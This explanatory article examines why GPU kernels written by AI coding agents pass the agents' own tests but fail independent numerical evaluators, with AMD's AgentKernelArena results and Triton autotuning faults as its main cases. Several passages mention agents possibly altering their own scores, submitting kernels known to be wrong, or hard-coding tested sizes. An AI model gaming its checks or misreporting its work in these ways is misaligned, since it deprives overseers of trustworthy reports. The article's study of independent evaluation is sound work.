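# AI-written GPU code that passes the agent's own checks but fails an independent numerical test

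## How an AI agent and an independent evaluator each check a GPU kernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Machine-learning models do nearly all their arithmetic in kernels, so faster kernels make a model cheaper to run. Engineers have long tuned the important ones by hand, but AI coding agents now do a growing share of this work. Such an agent is a language model with access to files and a command line. It writes a kernel, tests it, times it and tries again. Some kernels that pass the agent's tests still return wrong numbers, without crashing or producing a warning. The error shows up only when a separate program compares the kernel's output with that of code engineers already trust.

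Two correct kernels rarely produce identical numbers, so any check comparing their outputs has to allow some difference, and someone has to decide how much.

### What the agents write, and why

NVIDIA's *Programming Model* defines a kernel as a function that a program invokes to run on the GPU. Launching it starts many threads, which all run the same code in parallel. A very small example comes from Stanford's *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks in which a language model must replace code written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with its own kernels. The example adds two vectors of 128 numbers. In PyTorch this is a single expression, `a + b`. In the kernel version, each thread gets an index, checks that it is smaller than the length of the vectors, and adds the pair of numbers at that position. Threads start in blocks of 256, so half of them have nothing to add, and without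 the length check they would read and write memory past the end of the vectors. The PyTorch line is the reference, the trusted implementation whose output the new kernel must match.

CUDA, HIP and Triton are three programming systems that come up often in this field. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing. It usually gives the programmer control over individual threads, which NVIDIA writes in *Focus on Your Algorithm* can take considerable effort. HIP is AMD's close counterpart to CUDA. In Triton, the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data, and the compiler arranges most of the work within each block. Much of the tuning is then choosing good block sizes.

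According to Stanford, writing a fast kernel by hand can take weeks, since the best design depends on both the hardware details and the mathematics. Agents have become good at it. For a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, had agents produce a kernel for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. It ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models. The humans set up the workflow, enforced correctness rules and redirected the search when it stalled, but they neither reviewed nor edited the kernel code, so the evidence that it is correct has to come from tests.

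### Why a correct kernel gives slightly different numbers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Any digits that do not fit are lost. With three significant digits, for instance, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4.

This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, the 0.1 is lost because there aren't enough digits to store it alongside 10²⁰, and the final result is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is 0.1. In a less extreme example on the same page, adding eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gives 102 different totals, all tiny, although the exact sum is zero.

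Kernels add numbers in different orders because the order affects speed. One kernel may sum 100 numbers from first to last. Another may split them into five groups of twenty, have five parts of the GPU sum one group each, and then add the subtotals. When an agent changes a block size to gain speed, it often changes the order of addition too, which changes the last digits of the output.

A given kernel usually produces exactly the same output each time it runs on the same data, even though that output can differ from another correct kernel's. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times and got the same bits every time. Some kernels do vary from run to run, because their threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) concludes that a bit-for-bit test is impossible because correct kernels can add numbers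 in different orders.

How large the differences are depends on the data type (dtype), which is the number format a kernel uses. The usual measure of a format's coarseness is its unit roundoff, the largest relative error that rounding a single number can cause. Shi gives these values for the common formats:

| Format | Bits | Unit roundoff | In decimals | Typical use in a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
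| FP32 | 32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00000006 | running totals, row statistics |
| FP16 | 16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 | weights and intermediate values |
| BF16 | 16 | 2⁻⁸ | 0.004 | weights and intermediate values |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 2⁻⁴ | 0.06 | inputs to matrix multiplications |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, so it covers a wider range of magnitudes with fewer significant digits. FP8 E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448.

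Kernels commonly mix formats. A typical one reads BF16 inputs, adds them in an FP32 accumulator (the running total) and rounds the result to BF16 when it stores it. The accumulator's format matters because rounding errors accumulate over a long sum. In the classical worst case, the error relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values grows roughly as the number of terms times the unit roundoff. For 4,096 terms, that product is about 0.00024 in FP32. In BF16 it is 16, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy. Shi also gives a less pessimistic estimate, which treats roundings as random errors that average to zero and grows only with the square root of the number of terms. That estimate is about 0.000004 for FP32 and 0.25 for BF16.

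An AI agent can make a kernel faster by using a narrower number format. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 28 AI models ported 30 scientific kernels to CUDA, gives the NVIDIA B300's nominal peak rate as 75 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 2,250 trillion in FP16 or BF16, thirty times as many. The models used narrower formats without being prompted. Of the kernels that passed the numerical check, 66 did part of their work in a narrower format than the task's own and ran faster than the hardware limit for the original format. Many of these kernels recovered the lost accuracy by splitting each number into a high and a low part, so the low precision was not in itself a fault.

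### The tolerance test

Since exact agreement is out of reach, the usual check accepts an output that lies close enough to the reference. PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, the function that many kernel tests call, applies this condition to every element of the output:

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

atol sets an absolute allowance, the same for every element, and rtol sets a relative one, which grows with the magnitude of the reference value. The whole comparison fails if one element's error exceeds its allowance.

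PyTorch's defaults are an rtol of 0.00001 and an atol of 0.00000001, and its documentation gives examples with large and small values. Comparing 10,000 with 10,000.1 succeeds because the relative part alone permits a difference of about 0.1. Comparing 0.0000001 with 0.00000001 fails, although they differ by less than a ten-millionth, because the relative part is negligible so close to zero and atol effectively sets the limit.

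Kernel tests mostly set their own values for atol and rtol. For a reference value of 0.5, setting both to 0.01 allows an error of 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.015, while setting both to 0.0001 allows only 0.00015. Even if a kernel does all its arithmetic perfectly and rounds only once, at the end, to BF16, that rounding can shift a result near 0.5 by about 0.002, thirteen times what the tighter test allows. Using a BF16 reference would not help much, because the next BF16 number above 0.5 is 0.0039 away, so the tighter test would reject even a result one BF16 step from the reference.

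The looser setting, by contrast, can accept wrong outputs. At a reference value of 0.001, with atol and rtol at 0.01, the test accepts any output between about −0.009 and 0.011. That range includes zero and values with the wrong sign, such as −0.001.

### The agent's loop and the evaluator's sequence

An agent working on a kernel repeatedly edits the code, compiles it, tests the output, times it and decides what to change next. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which describes AMD's benchmark for such agents, includes an abridged log of a session in which Claude Code speeds up a mixture-of-experts kernel written in Triton. The agent first compiled the original and ran the correctness test. All five cases passed, and the first took 0.342 milliseconds. The agent then enlarged the blocks and changed how the kernel accumulates its products. The new version compiled,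 but the third test case exceeded its absolute tolerance. The agent reversed one of the block-size changes and adjusted the masking, the code that keeps threads from touching data beyond the edge of a matrix. All five cases passed again, and the first now took 0.298 milliseconds. Another change failed to compile because it needed more on-chip memory than the GPU has. The agent shrank the blocks, compiled again, passed the test and gained another 5%.

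Real sessions can be far longer. *FastKernels* (2026), which measures agents against kernels already in production, reports that the agents practitioners deploy iterate for hours on a single kernel. However long the session, the agent has almost nothing to judge its kernel by except the tests it runs. Those tests, whether supplied with the task or written by the agent, are the agent's own check.

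When the session ends, a central evaluator outside the agent's control rechecks the finished kernel from scratch. It compiles the kernel, runs it and compares the output with the reference. It measures speed only if the output passes, so a fast but wrong kernel gets no credit for its speed. In a worked example on AMD's developer blog, Younesian and colleagues describe this sequence for RMS normalisation, an operation that rescales each row of numbers by its root mean square. The evaluator runs the kernel on five input sizes, from 32 × 128 to 512 × 4,096, and compares the results with an FP32 reference, using absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01. It then does 10 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs.

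A separate evaluator makes comparisons fairer, because agents that timed their own kernels would each do it slightly differently. It also keeps an agent from altering its own score, accidentally or deliberately. AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* record that the company has moved compilation, testing, timing and scoring into code the agent cannot edit.

The two checks differ more in some benchmarks than in others. In AMD's set-up, the agent can run the task's correctness command as often as it likes, and the evaluator later runs the same command. *D2K-Bench* (2026) goes further and lets the agent submit versions to the evaluator during the session and read the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one example and a local check, but hid the real correctness test. The judge in *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) uses hidden, randomly varied inputs, while *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*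 (2026) describes an evaluator that adds corner cases to the random inputs. A disagreement between agent and evaluator therefore means more in some of these benchmarks than in others. When the test is hidden, the evaluator runs the kernel on inputs that the agent never tried, but when the agent had the same test, it may not have run the whole test on its final version.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

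A silent error occurs when a kernel runs to the end and returns a wrong numerical result with no crash, exception or warning. Unlike a compilation failure or a crash, it can be found only by comparing the numbers. That comparison can pass a wrong kernel, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. Rejecting the BF16 kernel that rounded once and missed the 0.0001 tolerance would be a false rejection, and accepting the kernel that returned zero in place of 0.001 would be a false acceptance.

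An independent evaluator can make both mistakes. After running their own hidden test, Zhang and colleagues had a second AI system look for bugs in the kernels that had passed, then ran those kernels on other inputs the task allowed. They rejected 28 kernels that their evaluator had accepted. Fourteen returned wrong outputs, including one that stopped before the end of a 2,000 × 1,501 grid. The rest had faults such as crashes and hangs.

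Widening a fixed tolerance tends to reject fewer correct kernels but accept more faulty ones, and narrowing it tends to do the reverse. This trade-off is Shi's main objection to hand-picked tolerances, and Shi proposes a different definition of correctness to address it. The specification gives the exact mathematical result and lists where a kernel may round and which formats it may round to. Any implementation that follows the list is correct, regardless of the order in which it adds. KernelBench used a simpler definition, counting a kernel as correct if its output matched the PyTorch version's within a set tolerance on five random inputs.

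The same kernel can be correct under one definition and incorrect under the other. In AMD's benchmark, Younesian and colleagues found a few HIP kernels that passed the agent's checks but violated the central evaluator's tolerance. The benchmark counts these kernels as failures, although Younesian and colleagues describe the outputs as "numerically acceptable" in their analysis. This leaves open which check should determine whether a kernel is correct.

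## What AMD found when it re-tested agents' kernels

In April 2026, Younesian and colleagues set coding agents to work on 196 kernel tasks, then re-tested everything the agents produced. Occasionally, HIP kernels passed the agents' checks but failed AMD's, even though the agents had the evaluator's own tests. The published explanations do not quite fit how the experiment worked.

### The tasks, the agents and the scoring

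In 24 of the tasks, called HIP-to-HIP, the agent gets a working HIP kernel and has to make it faster. In another 148, called Triton-to-Triton, it does the same with a Triton kernel. Of these 148 tasks, 118 come from vLLM, a program for running language models, and 30 come from ROCmBench, an existing set of Triton tasks for AMD GPUs. The remaining 24 tasks, called PyTorch-to-HIP, cover the same operations as the HIP-to-HIP ones, but the agent gets PyTorch code and has to write the HIP kernel itself.

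AI also helped build the benchmark. Language models generated the starting HIP kernels, which people then reviewed. For the vLLM tasks, an agent cut each kernel out of its surrounding code and wrote the test inputs and correctness checks. Another agent ran every task's scripts to look for problems, and AMD fixed or dropped the tasks that failed. The benchmark's tests are therefore partly AI-written too, and they can contain mistakes.

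The experiment covered eight pairings of agent and model. Cursor Agent ran with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Cursor's own Composer 2. Claude Code ran with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex ran with GPT-5.3-Codex. Each pairing attempted every task three times on an AMD Instinct MI300X, a data-centre GPU. An agent had an hour per task and was prompted to produce up to three versions of the kernel, but it could run as many commands as it liked.

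The central evaluator gave each finished kernel 20 points for compiling, 100 points for correct output and 100 points multiplied by its speedup. A correct kernel that ran 1.5 times as fast as the original therefore scored 270, while one that compiled but failed the correctness test scored 20. The best pairings reached average speedups of 6.69 on HIP-to-HIP tasks, 2.13 on Triton-to-Triton and 6.89 on PyTorch-to-HIP.

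### How often the central test failed a kernel

Younesian and colleagues studied the session logs of representative runs. They report that in HIP-to-HIP, where a run is one pairing's pass through all 24 tasks, one or two tasks per run passed the agent's internal checks but failed the central correctness test. If this happened in every run, the eight pairings, with three runs each, would have had 24 to 48 such failures in total.

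The correctness rates in the results tables imply far fewer failures, about five in 576 attempts (24 tasks, three runs, eight pairings). That is 0.9%, or roughly one failure in every five runs. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that "one or two" is a maximum, and Younesian and colleagues do write "at most" in their failure analysis. The five failures came from three pairings, and at least 19 of the 24 runs had none.

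At most five HIP-to-HIP kernels passed the agent's check and then failed the evaluator's. The five include every kernel that failed the central correctness test, and agents may have submitted some of them knowing they were wrong. The sample of 576 is also narrow, because it consists of repeated attempts at the same 24 operations.

For Triton-to-Triton, the tables imply about 17 failures in 3,552 attempts, or 0.5%. Cursor with Composer 2 accounts for more than half of them, at three to five per run. These counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The paper is also not fully consistent. For example, the text says Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had a perfect Triton record, but the table lists 99.8%, which would be one failure in 444.

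PyTorch-to-HIP also had about five correctness failures in 576 attempts, but 28 kernels did not compile, so nobody could mistake them for working ones. Most often the agent had left out or garbled the entry point that Python needs to load the compiled code. Cursor with GPT-5.4 failed this way on about seven of the 24 tasks in each run.

### What went wrong in the Triton kernels

One Triton failure closely fits the pattern of a silent error. The agent's version of moe_gemm, a kernel that does the matrix multiplications in a mixture-of-experts layer, passed all the standard FP16 tests but failed the FP8 ones. Younesian and colleagues say the tighter tolerances in the FP8 tests exposed rounding differences that the optimisation had introduced. They do not give the size of the differences, so the kernel may have been too inaccurate to use in FP8, or the FP8 limit may have been too strict for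 such a coarse format.

Autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, caused other silent errors. Some agents set up the autotuner wrongly, for instance by not telling it to clear an output buffer between trials, so numbers from one trial carried over into the next. The kernel then returned wrong results without an error message. Younesian and colleagues describe these as errors that agents "must diagnose and revert", which suggests that the agents' own tests caught at least some of them during the session. The errors are therefore stronger evidence that agents introduce silent errors than that agents miss them.

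Other failures produced a visible error. Triton compiles a kernel when a program runs it, and may compile it again for a new combination of parameters. In one case, an agent wrote a conditional in which one branch produced 1-bit values and the other 8-bit values. The kernel compiled for the standard inputs, but for certain combinations, such as Boolean data with zero-padding, the compiler stopped with a type-mismatch error. The evaluator recorded this as a correctness failure, although the kernel had not returned a wrong number. The 17 Triton failures therefore include both crashes and numerical errors, and Younesian and colleagues do not say how many of each.

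### Do the explanations fit?

Younesian and colleagues attribute the HIP-to-HIP failures to kernels that violated the tolerance with results that were "numerically acceptable but not bitwise-identical". This explanation is hard to follow, because a tolerance test does not require bitwise identity. Each of these kernels must have returned at least one value outside the tolerance.

The tolerances in AMD's published examples are fairly generous. The RMS normalisation task sets atol and rtol to 0.01, so an output near 1 fails only if it is off by more than about 0.02. The mixture-of-experts task sets both to 0.05, which raises the limit to about 0.1. If the HIP-to-HIP tasks use similar values, adding FP32 numbers in a different order would rarely cause a failure, because FP32 rounding errors are far smaller.

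The evaluator may have wrongly rejected these kernels because its limits were too tight for them, or the kernels may really have been wrong. "Numerically acceptable" implies some standard other than the test the kernels failed, but Younesian and colleagues do not say what it was. In their failure analysis, they neither name the HIP kernels nor give the size of any error, so a reader cannot check the judgement.

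The fault could also lie in the benchmark, since a correct kernel will fail if the reference is wrong. In July 2026 AMD corrected a GELU implementation that had been computing ReLU, another function that neural networks apply to each value separately. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, while GELU follows a smooth curve. For an input of −1, GELU gives about −0.16 and ReLU gives 0, a larger difference than a tolerance of 0.01 would allow. In the same release AMD fixed the accuracy of large sums in two other tasks, InnerProd and MaskedLanguageModel. All three operations are among the 24 that the April experiment used for its HIP tasks. The release notes do not link these faults to any of the April failures or make clear whether the errors were in a starting kernel or in a reference.

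Younesian and colleagues also say that central testing catches what agents miss because agents typically test only some of the input configurations. But the agents had the evaluator's own correctness script, which covered all five test cases each time Claude Code ran it in the published session. An agent that ran this script on its final kernel would have tested every configuration the evaluator did.

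Partial testing can still explain a failure if the agent skipped the supplied script or relied on its own smaller test. This would explain the moe_gemm kernel well, if the agent ran only the FP16 cases, and also the kernel with mismatched types. It is less convincing for the HIP-to-HIP failures, where nothing suggests that a particular configuration caused them. An agent might equally have tested everything and then made one more edit, or run out of time halfway through a change. A kernel whose output varies between runs could also pass once and fail the next time, if its error is close to the limit.

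To choose between these possibilities, we would need to know which version of the kernel each agent last tested, on which inputs, and with what result. Younesian and colleagues had session logs but do not report this. The benchmark's standard results file does not include it either. AMD's *AgentKernelArena configuration and API reference* (2026) lists the file's fields, which include the central verdict, the error message and the timings, but there is no field for what the agent had concluded when it finished. Anyone who repeats the experiment would have to recover this information from the logs.

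### Inputs that the agents never saw

A kernel can pass every supplied test and still fail on an input of a different size. To measure this, Younesian and colleagues had Cursor with Opus 4.6 read each task and write eight new input configurations, which the agents had not seen while working on their kernels. Some were two to four times larger or smaller than the originals. Others used awkward sizes such as 37 or 4,003, extreme proportions such as 1 × 65,536, or shapes from real transformer models.

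The evaluator ran both the original kernel and the agent's version on the same new inputs. It had to run both because an original kernel may not support every size either, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for a limit that was there from the start. The resulting measure is called conditional correctness:

P(agent's kernel correct | original kernel correct)

For example, if the original handles the new inputs in 20 tasks and the agent's kernels handle them in 18 of those 20, conditional correctness is 90%. This is a share of tasks, not inputs. A kernel that fails on one size out of eight apparently fails the whole task, since the normal correctness test requires it to pass on every shape.

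| Category | Lowest pairing | Highest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| HIP-to-HIP | 93.6% | 100% |
| Triton-to-Triton | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| PyTorch-to-HIP | 59.7% | 90.3% |

Agents that edited a working kernel mostly kept its ability to handle other sizes, and occasionally their version worked where the original had failed. Agents that wrote a kernel from scratch did worse, which Younesian and colleagues attribute to the agents hard-coding the sizes they had seen.

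The lowest figure, 59.7%, probably exaggerates the effect. It belongs to Cursor with GPT-5.4, whose kernels failed to compile on about seven of 24 tasks even with the original inputs. Conditional correctness compares the agent's kernel with the original one, whether or not the agent's kernel ever worked. The published numbers suggest that the broken kernels are counted, because eight to eleven failures per run give the reported range of 54–67% only if the total is all 24 tasks. In that case, only one to four failures per run were new. Over three runs, 59.7% of 72 is 43 successes, and about 51 kernels had compiled, so about 84% of the kernels that compiled also worked on the new inputs. The remaining 16% or so is still a substantial failure rate, but well below the 40% drop that the paper emphasises.

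Younesian and colleagues describe four of these failures individually:

| Kernel | Category | Agent and model | Result on a new input | Silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | PyTorch-to-HIP | Cursor, Opus 4.7 | Exception: 64 rows, but MAX_ROWS is 32 | No |
| KDLoss | HIP-to-HIP | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Exception: 37 channels, but MAX_C is 32 | No |
| count_expert_tokens | Triton-to-Triton | Cursor, Composer 2 | Error: size must be a power of 2 | No |
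| fla_fused_recurrent | Triton-to-Triton | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Output differs from the reference by up to 4.70 | Yes |

The Feedforward kernel ran 9.6 times as fast as the baseline on the original inputs. The agent had reserved on-chip memory for 32 rows, which was enough for the supplied tests, but the kernel stopped when it received 64. The error message names the limit, so the code evidently checked for it. Without such a check, a kernel can write past the end of its buffer and may return wrong numbers without raising an error. The KDLoss kernel, which had been 28.9 times as fast as the original, stopped for a similar reason.

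Only fla_fused_recurrent returned wrong numbers without an error, so a user with no reference to compare against would have had no warning. Younesian and colleagues think that the way the agent split up the work lets numerical error build up at other sequence lengths. This is plausible because each step of a recurrent operation uses the result of the step before. But a difference of 4.70 could also come from an ordinary programming mistake, such as mishandling the last, incomplete block of a sequence. Knowing the size of the correct values would help to tell the two apart, but the paper does not give it.

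Four examples are too few to estimate what share of the failures on new inputs are silent, and the conditional correctness figures do not separate crashes from wrong numbers. An ordinary benchmark run does not check for either kind of failure on new inputs. According to AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), that test is optional, and the user has to start it by hand after the run has finished.

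### Later results and newer models

AMD published a second set of results in July 2026, from a smaller selection of 44 tasks. Younesian and colleagues tested six pairings, again with models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and added GEAK, AMD's own agent for optimising kernels. All six pairings passed the correctness test on all 20 HIP-to-HIP tasks. The only failure on the 20 Triton-to-Triton tasks was by Cursor with Opus 4.6. If each pairing ran once, there were no failures in 120 HIP-to-HIP attempts. About one would be expected at April's rate, so the difference is too small to show an improvement. Younesian and colleagues caution that the correctness test "reduces but does not eliminate" the risk of subtle numerical faults, and they tell users to validate any kernel before deploying it.

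AMD's later reports on GEAK cover speed more than errors. AMD's *GEAK V3* gives results on AgentKernelArena tasks but counts a kernel only if it passed the correctness test, so its figures leave out the failures. The next version, described in AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026), ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never accepts an agent's own report of a speedup. A separate agent applies the change in a clean workspace and measures it again, and the system keeps the change only if it is both correct and faster. AMD does not report how many changes this second check rejected, which would directly measure how often the first agent was wrong. It gives only the speedups, which averaged 2.21x on 15 Triton kernels and 2.72x on 16 HIP kernels.

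Newer models have since replaced the ones AMD tested in April and are doing larger jobs on AMD hardware. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports Anthropic's account of using Claude Mythos Preview on the MI355X, a more recent AMD GPU. The model wrote almost all of the kernels and had prompt processing for one language model running in about three days, work that Anthropic says could previously take up to 12 months.

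## Autotuning settings that corrupt results without an error message

Triton's autotuner can make a kernel return wrong numbers even when the kernel's arithmetic is correct, as some agents in AMD's experiment found. The autotuner runs the kernel many times to find the fastest version before the caller gets an answer. If the kernel adds to its output instead of overwriting it, each of those runs changes the answer.

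Autotuning is still worthwhile because no single tuning setting is fastest everywhere. A setting fixes choices such as the block size and the number of warps (groups of threads that execute together). According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), Triton kernels need adjusting for particular workloads and do not perform equally well on different GPUs. Younesian and colleagues report that agents worked on Triton tasks mainly by editing tuning settings.

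### What the autotuner does on the first call

Triton's documentation gives an example kernel with two tuning settings: blocks of 128 with 4 warps, and blocks of 1,024 with 8 warps. The programmer also names a key, a list of arguments whose values determine when to tune again. In the example the key is the length of the input. Suppose a program calls this kernel for the first time, on 5,000 numbers:

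1. The autotuner looks for 5,000 in its table of earlier choices and finds nothing.
2. It launches the kernel repeatedly with blocks of 128, using the caller's own input and output buffers, and records the time.
3. It does the same with blocks of 1,024.
4. It stores the faster setting in the table under 5,000.
5. It launches the kernel once more with that setting, and the caller reads the output.

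The next call on 5,000 numbers uses the stored choice and goes straight to the final launch. A call on 6,000 numbers starts the trials again. A new process also repeats them, because Triton does not save the timings to disk by default.

Most kernels come through this unharmed, since each launch overwrites the last one's output with the same values.

### Kernels that add to their output

Some kernels split one sum among many blocks of threads, and each block adds its share to the same place in memory. The blocks use atomic additions so that no update is lost when two threads add to the total at the same time. The caller sets the output to zero, launches the kernel once and reads the total.

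Suppose the correct total is 3, and the autotuner times four settings 100 times each. The trials add 3 to the output 400 times, and the real launch adds it once more, so the caller gets 1,203. Nothing crashes, because each launch worked as intended.

The figure of 100 runs comes from *custom autotune*, an adapted copy of Triton's older autotuner, but the actual number varies. Triton's documentation for its timing function describes the 100 as a budget in milliseconds, with another 25 milliseconds for warming up. According to a copy of the code hosted by Farmonaut, the function runs the kernel five times to estimate how long one launch takes, then divides each budget by that estimate to get the number of launches. A launch of 0.1 milliseconds gives 5 + 250 + 1,000 = 1,255 launches per setting, so with four settings the answer would be about 5,000 times too large. A launch of 50 milliseconds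 gives only eight per setting, and the answer would be about 33 times too large. The estimate also varies slightly between runs, so the same faulty kernel can return a different wrong number each time.

Triton's documentation warns that autotuning trials update the output repeatedly. The programmer can prevent this from corrupting the result by listing the buffers that the kernel adds to in an option called reset_to_zero. The autotuner then clears those buffers before each trial and again before the real launch. Some agents in AMD's experiment left this option out. The mistake is easy to make because a kernel that was correct without an autotuner becomes wrong as soon as an agent gives it several settings to try.

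### Kernels that overwrite their input

An in-place kernel writes its output over its input, so each autotuning trial starts from the previous trial's result. If the kernel halves every number in a buffer, 401 launches turn any FP32 number into zero. Some in-place kernels, such as ReLU, are unaffected because applying them again changes nothing.

For a kernel that modifies its input in place, reset_to_zero would make matters worse by erasing the input. The right option is restore_value, which copies the buffer before each trial and puts it back afterwards. *custom autotune* has reset_to_zero but not restore_value, so its users have to protect in-place buffers themselves.

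The two options also give different results for a kernel that adds to a buffer already holding a number. Suppose the buffer holds 10 and the kernel should add 3:

| Option | First call | Later call, starting from 10 again |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,213 | 13 |
| reset_to_zero | 3 | 13 |
| restore_value | 13 | 13 |

An agent can also switch off reset_to_zero by accident. Triton lets the programmer give the autotuner a function, called a pre_hook, to run before each launch. This function replaces the built-in one that does the clearing, so the reset_to_zero line stays in the code but has no effect.

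PyTorch's compiler, which writes Triton kernels automatically, gives its autotuner a list of the arguments each kernel changes and a list of those that must be reset to zero, according to the PyTorch 2.6 source published by Debian. An agent writing a kernel by hand has to supply this information itself.

### Why a test can miss the error

In the table above, every call after the first is correct because the autotuner has already stored its choice and the kernel runs only once per call. A script that warms up the kernel, allocates a fresh buffer and then checks the output will therefore pass a kernel whose first call was wrong by a factor of 401.

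An agent and an evaluator can disagree about the same kernel on the same inputs when autotuning corrupts only the first call. An agent might time its kernel and then test it in the same process, so its test misses the error. The evaluator starts a new process, tests the first call and rejects the kernel. The evaluator is right, since anyone who uses the kernel will also make a first call. But if the evaluator runs warm-up calls before testing and the agent does not, the evaluator misses the error.

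The choice of key affects which test cases fail. If the key includes the input's length, the trials run again for every new length, and the first call at that length returns a wrong result. If the key leaves the length out, only the first of five test cases may fail, and the agent may look for a fault in how the kernel handles that size. Triton can optionally save the timings to disk, in which case the first run of a test fails, but a second run can reuse the saved timings, skip the trials and pass.

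The opposite error can occur when the caller doesn't clear the output buffer. The autotuner applies reset_to_zero only while it is tuning, so the first call starts with a cleared buffer and gives the right result, but later calls add to whatever the buffer already contained.

One human-written kernel, *flash attn triton*, avoids both errors. It is a copy of a Triton version of FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention in language models. Its backward pass, which computes gradients for training, adds to a buffer that the calling code never clears. The programmer attached a function that clears the buffer to each tuning setting, and Triton runs it before every launch, both in the tuning trials and in normal use. The kernel's key contains the sequence length divided by 32 and rounded down, so lengths from 992 to 1,023 share one tuning setting, and Triton runs the trials again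 at 1,024.

### Settings that compute different answers

Clearing the buffer does not help if one of the settings is wrong. Triton's autotuner compares only run times, so it will choose a faulty setting if that setting is the fastest. This may often happen, because a kernel that skips part of its work finishes sooner.

Autotuning can corrupt results when a program launches a fixed number of blocks. For example, a kernel that always launches eight blocks can process 1,024 rows at 128 rows per block, but only 512 of them at 64 rows per block. The smaller block size probably runs faster, so the autotuner picks it. The first call may still look right, because the trials with larger blocks have already filled in the missing rows. A later call with a new buffer leaves half of the output unwritten. The guide to Triton-Ascend, Huawei's version of Triton for its own AI chips, tells programmers to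 calculate the number of blocks from the block size, because otherwise the autotuner cannot guarantee that it launches each setting correctly.

Changing the block size can also break a kernel's masking at the end of an array. For a sequence of 192 items, three blocks of 64 fit exactly and need no mask. Two blocks of 128 cover 256 positions, so without a mask the kernel reads 64 items that do not belong to the sequence. An agent that tests only blocks of 64 will not notice that the mask is missing. The FlashAttention kernel checks whether each block size fits exactly and applies a mask if it does not. Comments in *flash_attn_triton.py*, another copy of the kernel, describe versions of the masking code that gave wrong results or had race conditions, in which the result depends on the order in which threads run.

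Other settings change the precision of a sum. To use more of the GPU, a setting may split one long sum into parts, store each partial total and add the totals at the end. Suppose the two halves of a sum come to 257 and −256. A kernel that computes the whole sum in one FP32 accumulator returns the exact answer, 1. If the kernel splits the sum and stores the partial totals in BF16, it returns 0, because BF16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. The FlashAttention kernel keeps its partial totals in FP32 and converts only the final result to a 16-bit format.

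Even among correct settings, the choice can determine whether a kernel returns exactly the same bits each time. One of FlashAttention's two backward settings works through the blocks in a fixed order. The other runs them in parallel and combines the results with atomic additions, whose order can vary.

### Pipelining faults

GPUs save time through pipelining, which means loading the next piece of data while computing on the current one. The number of pieces in progress at once is often part of the tuning setting. The kernel must wait until its threads have finished with a piece of memory before overwriting it, or some threads will read the wrong data. Whether that happens depends on timing, so a kernel can pass a test many times before it fails.

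*Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post by PyTorch developers, describes such a fault. The affected kernels load data repeatedly in a loop, using hardware that copies it in the background. Some lacked a fence, an instruction that orders each thread's reads before the next copy, and they occasionally returned wrong outputs. Each thread must execute the fence before the instruction that makes the threads wait for one another, because a fence covers only the thread that executes it. The developers fixed kernels in FBGEMM and torchao, two PyTorch libraries, and found that NVIDIA's race-condition detector had missed the fault. The post is about missing synchronisation rather than autotuning, but changing the number of pipeline stages changes the timing and could expose the same kind of error.

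In Triton, the compiler handles much of this synchronisation, so a compiler bug can make a kernel fail even if the kernel's own code is correct. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / triton-lang/triton issues and pull requests* lists a 2024 fix, number 4579, for a bug in how the compiler pipelined one of NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication instructions. It is unclear from the fix's title whether the bug produced wrong numbers or a crash.

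The FlashAttention programmer also suspected the compiler. In notes at the top of the file, the programmer describes fixing many race conditions at seven head dimensions (the lengths of the vectors that attention compares) and being "still not 100% confident" that none remained at others. Experienced people therefore make, or run into, the same kinds of error as agents. Of the cases described here, only AMD's involve code written by agents, and Younesian and colleagues do not say how many kernels were affected.

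### The agent and the evaluator may run different settings

Suppose two settings take 0.300 and 0.301 milliseconds, and the slower one has a broken mask. In the agent's session, the autotuner picks the correct setting and the kernel passes. In the evaluator's process, a small timing fluctuation makes the broken setting measure faster, so the autotuner picks it and the kernel fails. Each test result is correct for the setting that ran, but the kernel is faulty because a user could get either one. The autotuner is even more likely to choose differently on another GPU model.

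PyTorch's compiler turns this kind of autotuning off in deterministic mode because the timings vary between runs, as its source code in *triton heuristics* shows. For a Triton kernel, setting the environment variable TRITON_PRINT_AUTOTUNING to 1 prints the setting that autotuning chose. If the agent and the evaluator both recorded that setting, anyone investigating a disagreement could see whether they had run the same version of the kernel.

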